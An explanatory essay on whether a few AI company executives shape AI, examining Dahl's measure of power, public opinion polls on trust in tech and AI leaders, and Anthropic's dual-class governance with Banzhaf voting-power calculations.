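# Public trust in AI leaders and the influence of a few executives on AI

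## What does it mean to say that a few people shape AI?

A few companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and a small number of founders, chief executives and senior researchers run those companies. Many critics say that these people decide the course of the technology for everybody else, and some of those leaders agree. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told the American television programme *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making the decisions about AI (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*). When the interviewer, Anderson Cooper, asked who had elected Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘I’m deeply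 uncomfortable’*). He gave the same worry as a reason for regulating the industry.

Outside critics are harsher. Early in October 2026, Altman told Politico that the world should accept some bad things happening for the sake of AI's benefits. Austin (2026) objects in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that nobody elected Altman to make that choice, and that a few executives and officials are settling such matters in private meetings. Daly (2026) makes the same complaint more mildly in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, on behalf of teachers choosing classroom tools and residents weighing a proposed data centre. Daly cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that industry produced more than 90% of notable AI models in 2025.

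The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, has a more developed argument about firms more than individuals. In *Artificial Power* (2025), it names Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic as the key players. The institute says it became clear around 2012 that existing methods worked much better with more data and computing power. Companies that already owned both then hired the talent, and their laboratories became a dominant presence at the leading conferences. "Bigger is better" became the field's working assumption, which suited the firms that could afford it. In *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI*, a short statement from 2024, the institute's managing director, Myers West, adds that the same firms increasingly define researchers' career incentives and what counts as the leading edge. Through this influence, a company can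 steer research without giving orders to anyone outside it.

Cooper asked whether anyone had authorised these people to decide, whereas the AI Now Institute is making a claim about the effects companies have. Its argument would hold largely unchanged if every chief executive on the list retired tomorrow and their successors carried on as before. To show that particular *people* shape AI, one must also show that things would have gone differently if someone else had held the job, or if the person in it had made a different choice.

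### The companies and their leaders

A frontier AI company trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Each model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, computers run enormous amounts of text, images or other data through the model and repeatedly adjust the numbers to improve its predictions. The amount of calculation grows roughly with the size of the model multiplied by the amount of data, so doubling both takes about four times as much. Larger models trained on more data have generally performed better, so companies have kept increasing both. This takes compute, meaning specialised chips and the time to run them, and compute on this scale requires data centres, electricity and a great deal of outside investment. Running the finished model for customers takes still more compute.

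Amodei told Fortune (2023) that he was part of a group inside OpenAI that was among the first to believe more compute would keep improving models, almost without limit. He and six colleagues left and started Anthropic in 2021. Adding compute to improve models, once a minority view, is now the industry's standard strategy.

A White House ceremony in September 2026 gives a fair list of the companies involved. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, names the signatories of a voluntary safety plan as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Besides Altman and Amodei, people usually have in mind Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Google's main AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, grew out of a company that Demis Hassabis co-founded. Nvidia, led by Jensen Huang, matters because it designs the chips that most of the others depend on.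 Microsoft has backed OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have backed Anthropic, so the heads of those firms have some say too. Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, describes a handful of laboratories in the United States and China as dominating development.

### The case that nobody in particular decides

The opposing view is much older than AI. In the essay *Great Men*, the leadership scholar Kellerman recalls Leo Tolstoy comparing someone who credits Napoleon with moving history to someone who sees a herd of cattle and takes the front cow for its commander. Many academic historians also lean toward explaining wars and revolutions by economics, ideology, geography and climate. Kellerman considers the debate artificial because leaders and their circumstances both matter. That is surely right, but it doesn't help much with AI, where the dispute is over how much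 each matters.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, apply something close to Tolstoy's view to technology. Their company, Mechanize, aims to automate all work. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can slow but not stop. Their evidence includes that separate inventors often invent the same thing at about the same time, and that inventions tend to follow quickly once their ingredients exist. From Nvidia's revenue, they infer that enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. If hardware determined the timing, the executive who happened to be in charge deserves rather little of the credit or blame.

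The conclusion that full automation will come regardless is convenient for a company working on it, though the argument may still be sound. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, Drago reads the essay's message as an invitation to join what one cannot beat, and argues that people can still push some technologies ahead of others. Barnett and his co-authors concede that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, but they think people cannot forgo it altogether when it brings quick and overwhelming advantages. Even if they are right, a ten-year delay, a different owner or different laws could still matter enormously to everyone alive at the time, and their argument leaves room for individuals to affect all three.

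### Dahl's test

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl wrote that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Dahl imagines standing on a street corner and commanding all the drivers to keep to the right. They all do, but he has no power over them because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who diverts the same traffic down a side street does have power over the drivers.

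Dahl turned this into a measure. Let *p*₁ be the probability that B does something if A acts, and *p*₂ the probability that B does it if A does not act. The amount of A's power over B, in that one respect, is

*M* = *p*₁ − *p*₂

One of Dahl's examples is a student who has a one in a hundred chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request from the professor does not change that chance, so *M*, the difference in probability, is zero. A threat to fail the student raises the chance to 99 in a hundred, making *M* 0.98. If the two probabilities are equal, A has no power over B in that respect, whatever A's title. *M* can also be negative, as when a father's request to mow the lawn reliably makes his son go swimming instead. Dahl's measure does not depend on intention, whereas the sociologist Max Weber's definition, as Who Rules America quotes it, concerns the chance of realising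 one's own will even against resistance. This difference matters for AI because a leader who hopes to encourage caution but instead provokes rivals to hurry has influenced events by Dahl's measure, despite failing by Weber's.

In another of Dahl's examples, the president of the "XYZ Corporation" announces new policies, and the top officials always comply. But the head of the sales department proposed every one of those policies to the president beforehand, so someone who judged by the announcements alone would be wrong about who runs the firm. At a frontier AI company, an investor, a supplier of compute or a group of senior researchers might influence the chief executive in the same way.

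Dahl treated power as a relation between people. Because a technology is not a person, shaping AI has to mean changing what engineers, rivals, customers or legislators do, and changing the technology through them. Dahl also warned that real cases seldom supply the observations his formula needs, since no one can rerun a year to compare outcomes.

### A delayed model

In a hypothetical case, a chief executive plans to release a new model on 1 June but becomes worried about its safety and holds it back. On 1 July, a rival releases an equally capable model.

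The chief executive plainly had decision rights, the formal authority, by vote, contract or office, to settle a matter. Counterfactual influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without that person, or without that person's choice. With the original release, the public could use a model this capable on 30 June; with the delay, it could not. By 31 July, the public could use one either way. The executive's decision therefore determined whether the public had access in June, but had almost no effect on access for the rest of the year.

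Even this sum is correct only if the rival would have released on 1 July regardless. It might have rushed out its model in June to answer a competitor's launch. Or the delay might have relieved the pressure, so that the rival spent a few extra weeks on testing. The release dates alone are not enough to tell which is true, and most arguments about the influence of AI leaders have a similar problem.

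A leader is replaceable to the extent that someone else in the same position would have done the same thing. This is separate from how much the decision mattered. If the board and the safety staff would have talked any chief executive into the delay, this one was replaceable, however much the delay mattered. If nearly anyone else would have gone ahead, the choice was personal, even though a rival cancelled most of its effect within a month. Angelo reports that Amodei has said there is "a certain randomness" in how a few people come to lead these companies. This implies that other people could have had the job, but not that the leaders are interchangeable. If those others would have run things very differently, the role of chance in the selection makes it matter more who got the job.

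A structural constraint is a pressure, such as competition or the need for capital, that narrows the choices of whoever is in charge. The executive in the example can probably wait a month, but after a year the company might lose its customers and its next round of investment. In a podcast that Rogelberg quotes, Amodei said Anthropic is under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure". Such statements deserve some suspicion, because a constraint can also serve as an excuse. In *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, Rhodes (2026) complains that the AI companies say only the government can slow them down, that the government says the market will set the pace, and that both point to a race with China. He calls this powerlessness an illusion.

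Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that Amodei, Altman and Musk asked the industry to slow down in September 2026, and that President Trump rejected the idea two days later. One can take this as proof that even three of the most powerful people in AI, asking together, could not change its pace. Rhodes would answer that leaders such as Amodei keep issuing warnings without changing course at the companies they built. Both readings can be true, because an executive can have full authority over one company and still expect a slowdown there to achieve little unless the others join in. According to Austin, the companies describe antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, as the biggest barrier to coordinating on safety.

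### Pace, direction, control and rules

"Shaping AI" can mean changing at least four things: how fast AI advances, its technical direction, who controls it, and the rules that govern it. Dahl gives a reason for not adding these together. He could get ten students to an examination on a Friday afternoon almost without fail, while the New Haven police could stop about half the drivers near his office from overstaying their parking time. He saw no sensible way to say which had more power, because he and the police influenced different people in different respects. A single ranking of the most powerful people in AI has the same problem, since it compares influence over different things.

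Delaying the model set AI development back by a month at most. It did not change the technical direction if both companies used similar methods. Its effect on control could be considerable, because the rival may have gained customers, revenue and recruits that the more cautious company never won back. The rules might change if the executive explained the delay in public and legislators noticed, or they might stay the same.

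Real leaders are likely to show the same unevenness. The executives who failed to win a slowdown in mid-September had joined a deal by the end of the month that, according to Duball, keeps the United States to self-regulation, with independent audits and stronger internal controls. The companies were therefore included in discussions about rules days after their leaders had made little visible headway on slowing AI development. It is unclear whether they changed the outcome, because the president convened the meeting and had already dismissed calls for regulation. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* quotes him as saying that the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT". As in the XYZ Corporation example, joining the deal does not show whose policy it was.

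### What would count as evidence

Because the four outcomes come apart, so does the evidence.

| Outcome | Evidence for large personal influence | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | Comparable models arrive much earlier or later across the industry after one leader's choice | Rivals reach the same capability at about the same time whatever that leader does |
| Technical direction | Someone backs an unfashionable method when no other group is close to it | Several groups arrive at the method separately |
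| Who controls AI | A founder's choice leaves a company in hands that its investors would not have chosen | Companies with the same need for capital end up with similar owners, whoever founded them |
| Rules | Officials change a policy after a leader intervenes, having been on course for another | Officials had already settled on the policy, or ignore the intervention |

Company charters and voting records can establish who holds decision rights, but they leave every row of the table unresolved. Testimony from the leaders themselves is weak evidence, because a founder who is raising money has reason to sound indispensable, and the same founder under criticism has reason to say that competitors left no choice. Better evidence comes from comparing cases, such as companies before and after a sudden change of leader, inventions that several people made independently, and laws that passed in one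 place and failed in another. Much of this evidence comes from outside AI, where there are more cases to compare, and it applies only to the extent that frontier AI companies resemble the firms and governments in those studies.

Opinion surveys help show whether the public accepts a few people shaping AI, which is a separate question from how much influence those people have or whether they have a right to it. A popular executive may change a great deal without having any more right to do so than a distrusted one who changes very little.

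## How far do people trust the leaders of AI companies?

Most Americans have little or no confidence in the people who run technology companies. In November 2026 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan survey organisation, asked US adults how much confidence they had in various groups to act in the public's best interests. *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (Ludwig, 2026) reports that 33% had either a great deal (4%) or a fair amount (29%) of confidence in technology leaders. Another 45% had little and 22% had none, according to *One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds* (2026), a news report on Pew's detailed results.

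On the same measure, the military got 75%, police officers 71%, religious leaders 56%, journalists 52% and business leaders 38%. *Americans' confidence in scientists* (Kikuchi, 2026) reports 77% for scientists in an earlier Pew survey. Elected officials got 32%, which effectively ties them with technology leaders for last, although Ludwig describes the figure for technology leaders as lower than for the other groups. The tie is awkward for critics of the companies, since elected officials are the usual alternative to leaving AI to executives.

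The polling firm SSRS surveyed 3,525 adults for Pew between 16 and 23 November, most of them online and 128 by telephone. Pew recruits its panel by random sampling, whereas many online polls rely on volunteers. SSRS asked 1,754 people about technology leaders and the rest about business leaders. The margin of error for the technology question is 2.6 percentage points either way. Because the two figures come from separate groups, the margin on the difference between them is larger, about √(2.6² + 2.6²) = 3.7 points. The gap is five points, so Americans probably trust technology leaders less than business leaders in general.

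"Technology company leaders" covers much more than AI, though, and a respondent might have been thinking of a social network or the maker of their phone. In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults a question closer to the subject, about how much confidence they had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly (*American Trends Panel Wave 187*, 2026). Of these, 2% had a great deal, 6% quite a bit, 25% some, 38% not too much and 21% none, while 6% were not sure. The share who trust the companies is again 33% if "some" confidence counts as trust, but 8% if trust requires at least "quite a bit". Opinion had barely changed since August 2024, when 32% had at least some confidence.

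That question was about companies. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026), a one-question poll of Americans dated 13 November, is about the leaders, but it covers them as a group and doesn't specify a task. Someone who admires one executive and dislikes another has to combine those opinions into one rating.

### Named executives

Other pollsters have asked about individuals. In a poll published in August 2026, the business news channel CNBC and Generation Lab asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 about nine executives. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the question as "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" According to TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026), Satya Nadella of Microsoft came first with 35%, ahead of Altman (31%), Musk (30%) and Zuckerberg (29%).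 Huang was fifth, followed by Google's Sundar Pichai (26%) and Amodei (24%). Peter Thiel (21%) and Alex Karp (19%), the chairman and the chief executive of the software company Palantir, came last.

Everyone else chose "don't trust" (69% for Altman and 81% for Karp, for example). The two answers add up to 100%, so a 20-year-old who had never heard of Karp could not say so. Such a person would probably pick "don't trust", since few people would trust a stranger with something important.

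A ranking can reverse when people answer "don't trust" about executives they don't know. Suppose 80 of every 100 people know of one executive and 40 of them trust her, while only 30 know of a second executive and 20 of them trust him. If everyone who doesn't know of an executive answers "don't trust", she scores 40% and he scores 20%, even though two-thirds of the people who know of him trust him, compared with half for her. Something similar may have lowered Amodei's score. In Pew's February survey, 44% of adults used ChatGPT and only 6% used Claude, so Altman is presumably better known. It is unknown how much of the seven-point gap between them this explains, because the published results don't separate people who distrust Amodei from people who don't know who he is.

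Two polls for the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that wants to curb the power of large technology companies, did let respondents say they were unsure or had no opinion. Public Policy Polling's *National Survey Results* (2025) found that 36% of registered voters were not sure what they thought of Altman. Six months later, Tech Oversight's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), conducted by Morning Consult, put the share without an opinion at 44%.

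| Poll | Respondents | Positive about Altman | Negative about Altman | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Policy Polling, June 2025 | 541 registered voters | 14% favourable | 50% unfavourable | 36% |
| Tech Oversight, December 2025 | 1,800 registered voters | 26% favourable | 30% unfavourable | 44% |
| CNBC and Generation Lab, August 2026 | Over 1,000 adults aged 18 to 34 | 31% trust | 69% don't trust | Not an option |

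Among voters with an opinion, Altman's favourable share rose from 22% in the first poll to 46% in the second, but the change of polling firm probably explains most of the rise. Zuckerberg's ratings improved just as sharply, from 15% favourable and 74% unfavourable to 33% and 49%, and it seems unlikely that both men became so much more popular in half a year. Public Policy Polling reached a third of its sample by landline and the rest by text message, and with only 541 respondents its margin of error is about four points. *How Americans view Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg* (Sakla, 2025) reports that in early 2025, before both polls, Pew found two-thirds of adults unfavourable to Zuckerberg and 54% unfavourable to Musk. Those results are closer to the first poll than to the second.

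In both Tech Oversight polls, more voters disliked Altman than liked him, and more than a third had no view. Those findings are probably reliable, but the polls are not a reliable measure of exactly how unpopular he is. It makes little sense to compare the 69% who "don't trust" him with the 30% who view him unfavourably and conclude that distrust has doubled.

### Who pays for the questions

Tech Oversight has an interest in results that make executives look unpopular, and a sponsor can usually get such results without altering the figures, by choosing the questions and how to describe the answers. Tech Oversight (2025) announced that "an overwhelming majority of Americans" disapproved of the chief executives of the big technology companies. This fits the ratings for Zuckerberg and for Amazon's Jeff Bezos, whom 67% viewed unfavourably. It doesn't fit the ratings for Altman, whom exactly half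 of voters viewed unfavourably, or for Apple's Tim Cook, whom 44% viewed unfavourably and 31% favourably.

Some of the wording was also loaded. The pollster asked voters whether they would support a tax on the large technology companies "to make them pay their fair share", and 72% said they would. Few people oppose companies paying their fair share, so a neutral question about the same tax would probably have found less support, though it might still have found a majority.

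The Little Tech Association commissioned YouGov to survey 1,275 US adults in July 2026. Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* reports that 71% thought the large technology companies and their chief executives had too much power, while 2% thought they had too little. In the same survey, 68% supported using existing antitrust laws against technology companies, which the association's members also want. The association has a commercial interest in the subject because it represents about 200 technology companies and wants checks on their bigger rivals. Its largest funders include the start-up investor Y Combinator and the firms Proton, Replit and Yelp.

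In a December 2025 Tech Oversight poll, 61% of respondents said technology companies had too much influence in Washington, 19% said they did not, and 20% were unsure. Pew, which does no advocacy, provides a rough independent check. *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much* (St. Aubin, 2026) reports Pew's June 2026 finding that 69% of adults thought social media companies had too much power and influence in politics, while 22% thought they had about the right amount. Only 55% said news organisations had too much, so respondents were not simply criticising every powerful institution equally.

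These polls suggest that a clear majority of Americans think the large technology companies are too powerful. It is less certain whether they think the same of AI leaders, because social media companies and AI companies only partly overlap and none of the polls asked about the power of a named person.

News organisations attract readers with polls, such as a ranking of distrusted billionaires, and universities get publicity from theirs. Neither has as plain an interest in a particular answer as an advocacy group does, but both benefit more when the result is striking.

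### The person, the company and the technology

In the CNBC poll, Altman ranked second among the executives and Amodei seventh, third from last. Their companies ranked in the opposite order in the 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100, a ranking of the reputations of the most visible brands in the US, published by the news organisation Axios and the pollster Harris. Amodei's company, Anthropic, came 15th, and Altman's, OpenAI, came 68th.

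The two polls measured different things and had different respondents, as CNBC's were all under 35. People who don't know who runs a company can still think well of it because of its products or its part in a public dispute. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused the Trump administration's demand to lift safeguards against the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Axios mentions the refusal next to the ranking, but the ranking alone doesn't show that the refusal improved Anthropic's position. Ratings of a chief executive and of the company are poor guides to each other.

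Opinion of the technology itself is different again, and whether most Americans appear to think AI harmful or to have mixed feelings about it depends on the answer choices a poll offers. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March, found that 55% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34% more good than harm. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a study with Bentley University, also let people answer that AI did equal amounts of both. In that poll, 52% chose equal amounts, 39% more harm, and 9% more good. The share who saw more harm than good rose over the year in both polls, from 44% to 55% in Quinnipiac's and from 31% to 39% in Gallup's.

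Trust in businesses fell less. In the Gallup study, 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, that share fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. CNBC polled roughly this age group, so a poll of all adults would probably show more trust in the executives.

People also keep using these companies' products. In the Little Tech Association's survey, 72% of respondents had used AI in the previous three months, and more than three in five of those users reported a good experience. But fewer than one in five respondents trusted the large technology companies to manage AI's development and deployment. Someone can find a chatbot useful and still not want its maker to decide how far the technology should go.

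### Differences between parties and countries

Quinnipiac asked respondents whether the people or organisations leading AI development represent their interests, which comes closer than most questions to measuring public acceptance. Only 5% thought they did, 47% thought they did not, and 46% didn't know enough to say.

| Group | Represent my interests | Do not | Don't know enough |
|---|---|---|---|
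| All adults | 5% | 47% | 46% |
| Republicans | 5% | 35% | 56% |
| Democrats | 4% | 54% | 42% |
| Independents | 4% | 54% | 40% |

Republicans look less hostile than Democrats here, but they are hardly more supportive. They are more likely to have no opinion.

Until recently, Democrats were friendlier to AI than Republicans were. OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and Axios puts the gap at 12 points in 2026. For Anthropic, the gap is one point. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a similar shift, based on a university project that has tracked opinion since late 2024. When the project began, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026 the figures were 44% and 56%, although overall confidence had stayed at about 46%.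 The Rutgers team surveyed 5,154 people from a volunteer online panel, so the exact levels are less dependable than Pew's, but the choice of panel is unlikely to explain such a large swing between two waves of the same project.

The timing suggests that many voters may have adjusted their view of the companies to match their view of President Trump, who took office in January 2025 and embraced the industry. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* describes the same kind of change in confidence that the government can regulate AI. Gallup's results only partly fit this explanation. Republicans were still the party most trusting of businesses in 2026, but their trust had fallen from 41% to 35% in a year, the largest drop of any political group.

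Surveys outside the United States cover companies and governments more than the people in charge. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five people in Britain are not fans of the AI giants. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* finds that tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular there than AI companies.

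In *The AI Trust Report*, Laughlin describes AI as one of the least trusted US industries tracked by Morning Consult, which sells opinion data to businesses. But Laughlin also reports that trust is stable or rising in most countries outside the English-speaking world, so American polls are a poor guide to what people worldwide think of AI companies. *What does the public think about AI*, an older review by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, found broad support across countries for managing AI carefully, but only low to moderate trust in technology companies or governments to do it well.

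### Whom people want to decide

In the June 2025 poll for Tech Oversight, only 7% of American voters said they trusted technology executives most to make policy on technology issues such as AI. Another 28% chose state governments and 24% chose the federal government. The largest group, 41%, was not sure.

The answers here also depend on the options offered. In the CNBC poll, 40% of young adults wanted the federal government to set the rules for AI, 36% preferred an independent expert body, which was not an option for Tech Oversight's voters, and only 8% wanted no regulation. Just Capital, an organisation that studies how companies can win public trust and offers them a product for comparing their disclosures, described industry's role in terms more favourable to business. In its survey of 1,000 US adults on 18 August 2026, 18% chose oversight by an industry coalition, 11% chose an association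 of industry leaders supervised by Congress, and 20% were not sure. An association sounds more respectable than a few bosses, even if the same people would run it, and the two industry options together drew 29%, about four times the share that picked "big tech executives" in the earlier poll.

Daily users of AI were more likely to choose either option, with 29% choosing the coalition and 18% the supervised association. They may trust the industry more because they know its products, or they may use the products because they already trusted the industry, and a single survey can't show which.

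Most Americans want the government to do more to regulate AI but doubt that it will do so well. Quinnipiac found that 74% of adults thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, including 59% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats. But in Pew's February survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in August 2024, and 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The Next Web's *Stanford’s annual AI report finds a widening gap* notes that trust in the national government to regulate AI is lower in the United States than in any other country surveyed.

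These views are compatible, because a person can think that a job belongs to the government and still expect the government to do it badly. They may also prefer a different level of government. In December 2025, after President Trump signed an order restricting state AI laws, 57% of voters in Tech Oversight's poll wanted states to be able to pass such laws and 24% wanted to stop them from doing so. But nearly half of the respondents in the Little Tech Association's survey trusted none of the institutions it listed, from small businesses to Congress, to manage AI. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026*, the only people that more respondents trusted than distrusted were themselves, their families and their friends.

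### Competence and motives

Surveys about AI leaders often don't separate distrust of their motives from distrust of their competence. A person can have one doubt without the other. A patient, for example, may trust a surgeon's skill but suspect that the operation is unnecessary and recommended for profit, or may believe the surgeon means well but worry about a shaking hand.

Pew's November question, on acting in the public's best interests, is mostly about motives. YouGov's *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), a British question from September, is about whether AI companies are competent enough to control their models and prevent people from using them to hack confidential data. Someone who thinks well of every AI chief executive could still answer that they have no confidence at all. The phrase in the CNBC poll, "act responsibly", covers both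 motives and competence, because acting responsibly requires meaning well and knowing what you are doing.

Public Policy Polling asked only about motives. It listed things that technology companies and their heads had done to appeal to the Trump administration, such as donating to the inaugural fund, and asked whether they really believed in what they were doing. 17% of voters thought they did, and 70% thought they were just trying to please Trump. The preamble mentioned critics of the executives but no defenders, so the 70% is probably somewhat high. Even if those voters are right about the executives' motives, the executives may still be very good at making models safe.

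The distinction also affects Pew's comparison of companies and government. Pew asked whether companies would act *responsibly* and whether the government would regulate *effectively*. Someone who thinks companies are greedy and officials are inept would rate both low, but for different reasons. The eight-point difference between the two results therefore doesn't show that Americans generally trust companies more than government.

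The remedies differ too. If people doubt a company's competence, independent tests of its models could settle some of that doubt. Passing a test would do much less to reassure people who think the company will drop its precautions as soon as they cost too much money. Those people have more reason to want binding rules or to want the right to decide given to someone else.

### Trust, trustworthiness and power

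A leader is trustworthy if they would do what people rely on them to do. Polls measure whether people believe a leader is trustworthy, and people can trust a leader too much or too little. OpenAI's reputation is much better among Republicans than among Democrats. Since both are judging the same company, either one party is misjudging it or the two are applying different standards.

Many respondents also have little knowledge on which to base their answers. The Rutgers researchers asked people to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and the average score was 48%, about what guessing would produce. Daily users averaged 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics of how AI works. The test covered only the technology, but people probably don't know the characters of its executives any better.

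Quinnipiac's results give only slight support to the idea that people would trust AI leaders more if they knew more about AI. Among adults who said they knew a great deal about AI, 64% thought its leaders did not represent their interests, compared with 29% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Much of this difference arises because the second group mostly declined to answer. Among people who took a side, only about 12% of the first group felt represented, compared with 3% of the second.

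It can also be sensible to distrust an honest person when there is no good way to tell that they are honest. The public cannot see inside AI companies, and businesses in general volunteer little about how they handle AI. Just Capital (2026) looked for nine kinds of AI disclosure by large US companies and found that most made one or none. The most common disclosure, that the board oversees AI, came from only 26% of them. An executive who deserves trust might therefore still get a low rating.

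Trust ratings are a poor measure of power. Technology leaders and elected officials have almost the same score in Pew's survey, and the military, which has a great deal of power, has more than twice as much public confidence as either. Karp's last place in the CNBC poll doesn't show whether he is more or less influential than Nadella.

Polls that ask directly about power measure what people believe about it. Those beliefs are hard to interpret because "too much power" combines an estimate of how much power someone has with a view of how much they should have. A person who thinks that no private company should have any say over AI policy would answer "too much" even if the companies had little influence. Very few respondents could apply Dahl's test to anyone. Distrust might even reduce the power of AI leaders, if it leads voters and legislators to restrict what their companies may do.

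## Who has the power to decide inside AI companies?

In an ordinary public company, shareholders elect the board of directors with one vote per share, and the board hires and can dismiss the chief executive. Several frontier AI companies have changed this so that outsiders can supply most of the money without gaining control. They mostly use special voting shares, which give their holders a larger share of the votes than of the company's value. Investors have grown used to such shares. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures cited in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

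Anthropic's governance structure is unusually complicated. It is also unusually well documented, because the company had to describe it before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, and the founders for their own stakes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
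| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. Two of those three are Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, who chairs the board. The other founders with a say over the Class F share are Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) points out that Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, has no say over it. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders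 who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it was still fair to call Mann a co-founder.

The seven founders hold 50.1% of the general vote but own only an estimated 10% of the company. Lichtenberg reports that each founder has about 240 million ordinary shares, and that a separate block of 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company. That implies roughly 17 billion shares in all, so each founder owns about 1.4%. They have promised to give away 80% of their stakes, which would leave them with about 2% of the company and the same 50.1% of the general vote. Amazon and Google have no general vote, although they owned 14.6% and 13.4% of the company after the sale, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*.

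### The arithmetic of a vote

A share of the votes can be a misleading measure of power. In 1965 the American lawyer John Banzhaf examined a county board in New York where one district had 21 of the 115 votes and could never change a result, because any two of the three largest districts already had a majority. Banzhaf proposed counting how often a voter's switch would make a difference. List every way in which the other voters could split between yes and no, and find the splits in which this voter decides the outcome. With *n* voters,

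power of a voter = (splits in which that voter is decisive) ÷ 2ⁿ⁻¹

Suppose three large investors own all of Anthropic's Class A stock. They can vote yes or no in 2³ = 8 combinations. The founders' share outweighs their votes in all eight, so it carries 100% of the power and each investor has none. The result would be the same with three million investors. Holding 49.9% of the general vote gives investors no more power than holding 1% would.

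Control then passes to a vote among the seven founders. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report, explains that a majority directs the share, so four votes are enough. A founder's vote is decisive when exactly three of the other six vote yes. This happens in 20 of the 2⁶ = 64 ways the other six can vote, so each founder has a voting power of 20/64, or 31%.

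The calculation treats every split as equally likely, which is doubtful for people who have worked together for years, two of whom are brother and sister. If the Amodeis always voted together, they would be decisive in 20 of the 32 ways the other five could split, or 63%. Each of the other founders' power would fall to 25%. Nobody outside the group can check how they vote, but the example shows that an alliance can hold much more than its share of power even when every member has an equal vote.

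Public shareholders do have one way in. If most of the founders cannot agree, Lichtenberg reports, the Class F share follows the split among the Class A votes. Seven people who all vote yes or no cannot tie. Six can, so the rule starts to matter once a founder leaves. Three of the six would vote each way in 20 of 64 splits, and Class A would then settle the matter. Treated as a single bloc, the public shareholders would have a power of 31%, the same as each remaining founder. They would, in effect, inherit the empty seat. (They would share it with the founders, who own Class A stock too.)

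The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have been left in the founders' company for 90 days. Until then, control can pass to fewer and fewer people as members leave. If only three remain, any two of them could direct a majority of the general vote.

### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Anthropic acknowledges that this legal form lets directors put the public first but makes them answerable only to shareholders. The trust is supposed to provide a counterweight by choosing most of the board, and its trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company.

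The four trustees at the time of the sale were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat was empty. Existing trustees choose new ones for one-year terms, which can be renewed without limit. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, quotes the law scholar Kevin Frazier calling the selection "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped to pick the first trustees, and they still hear about new ones in advance through a board committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic has used an exemption from the stock exchange's rules to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. The advance notice gives her a chance to object, but not a veto.

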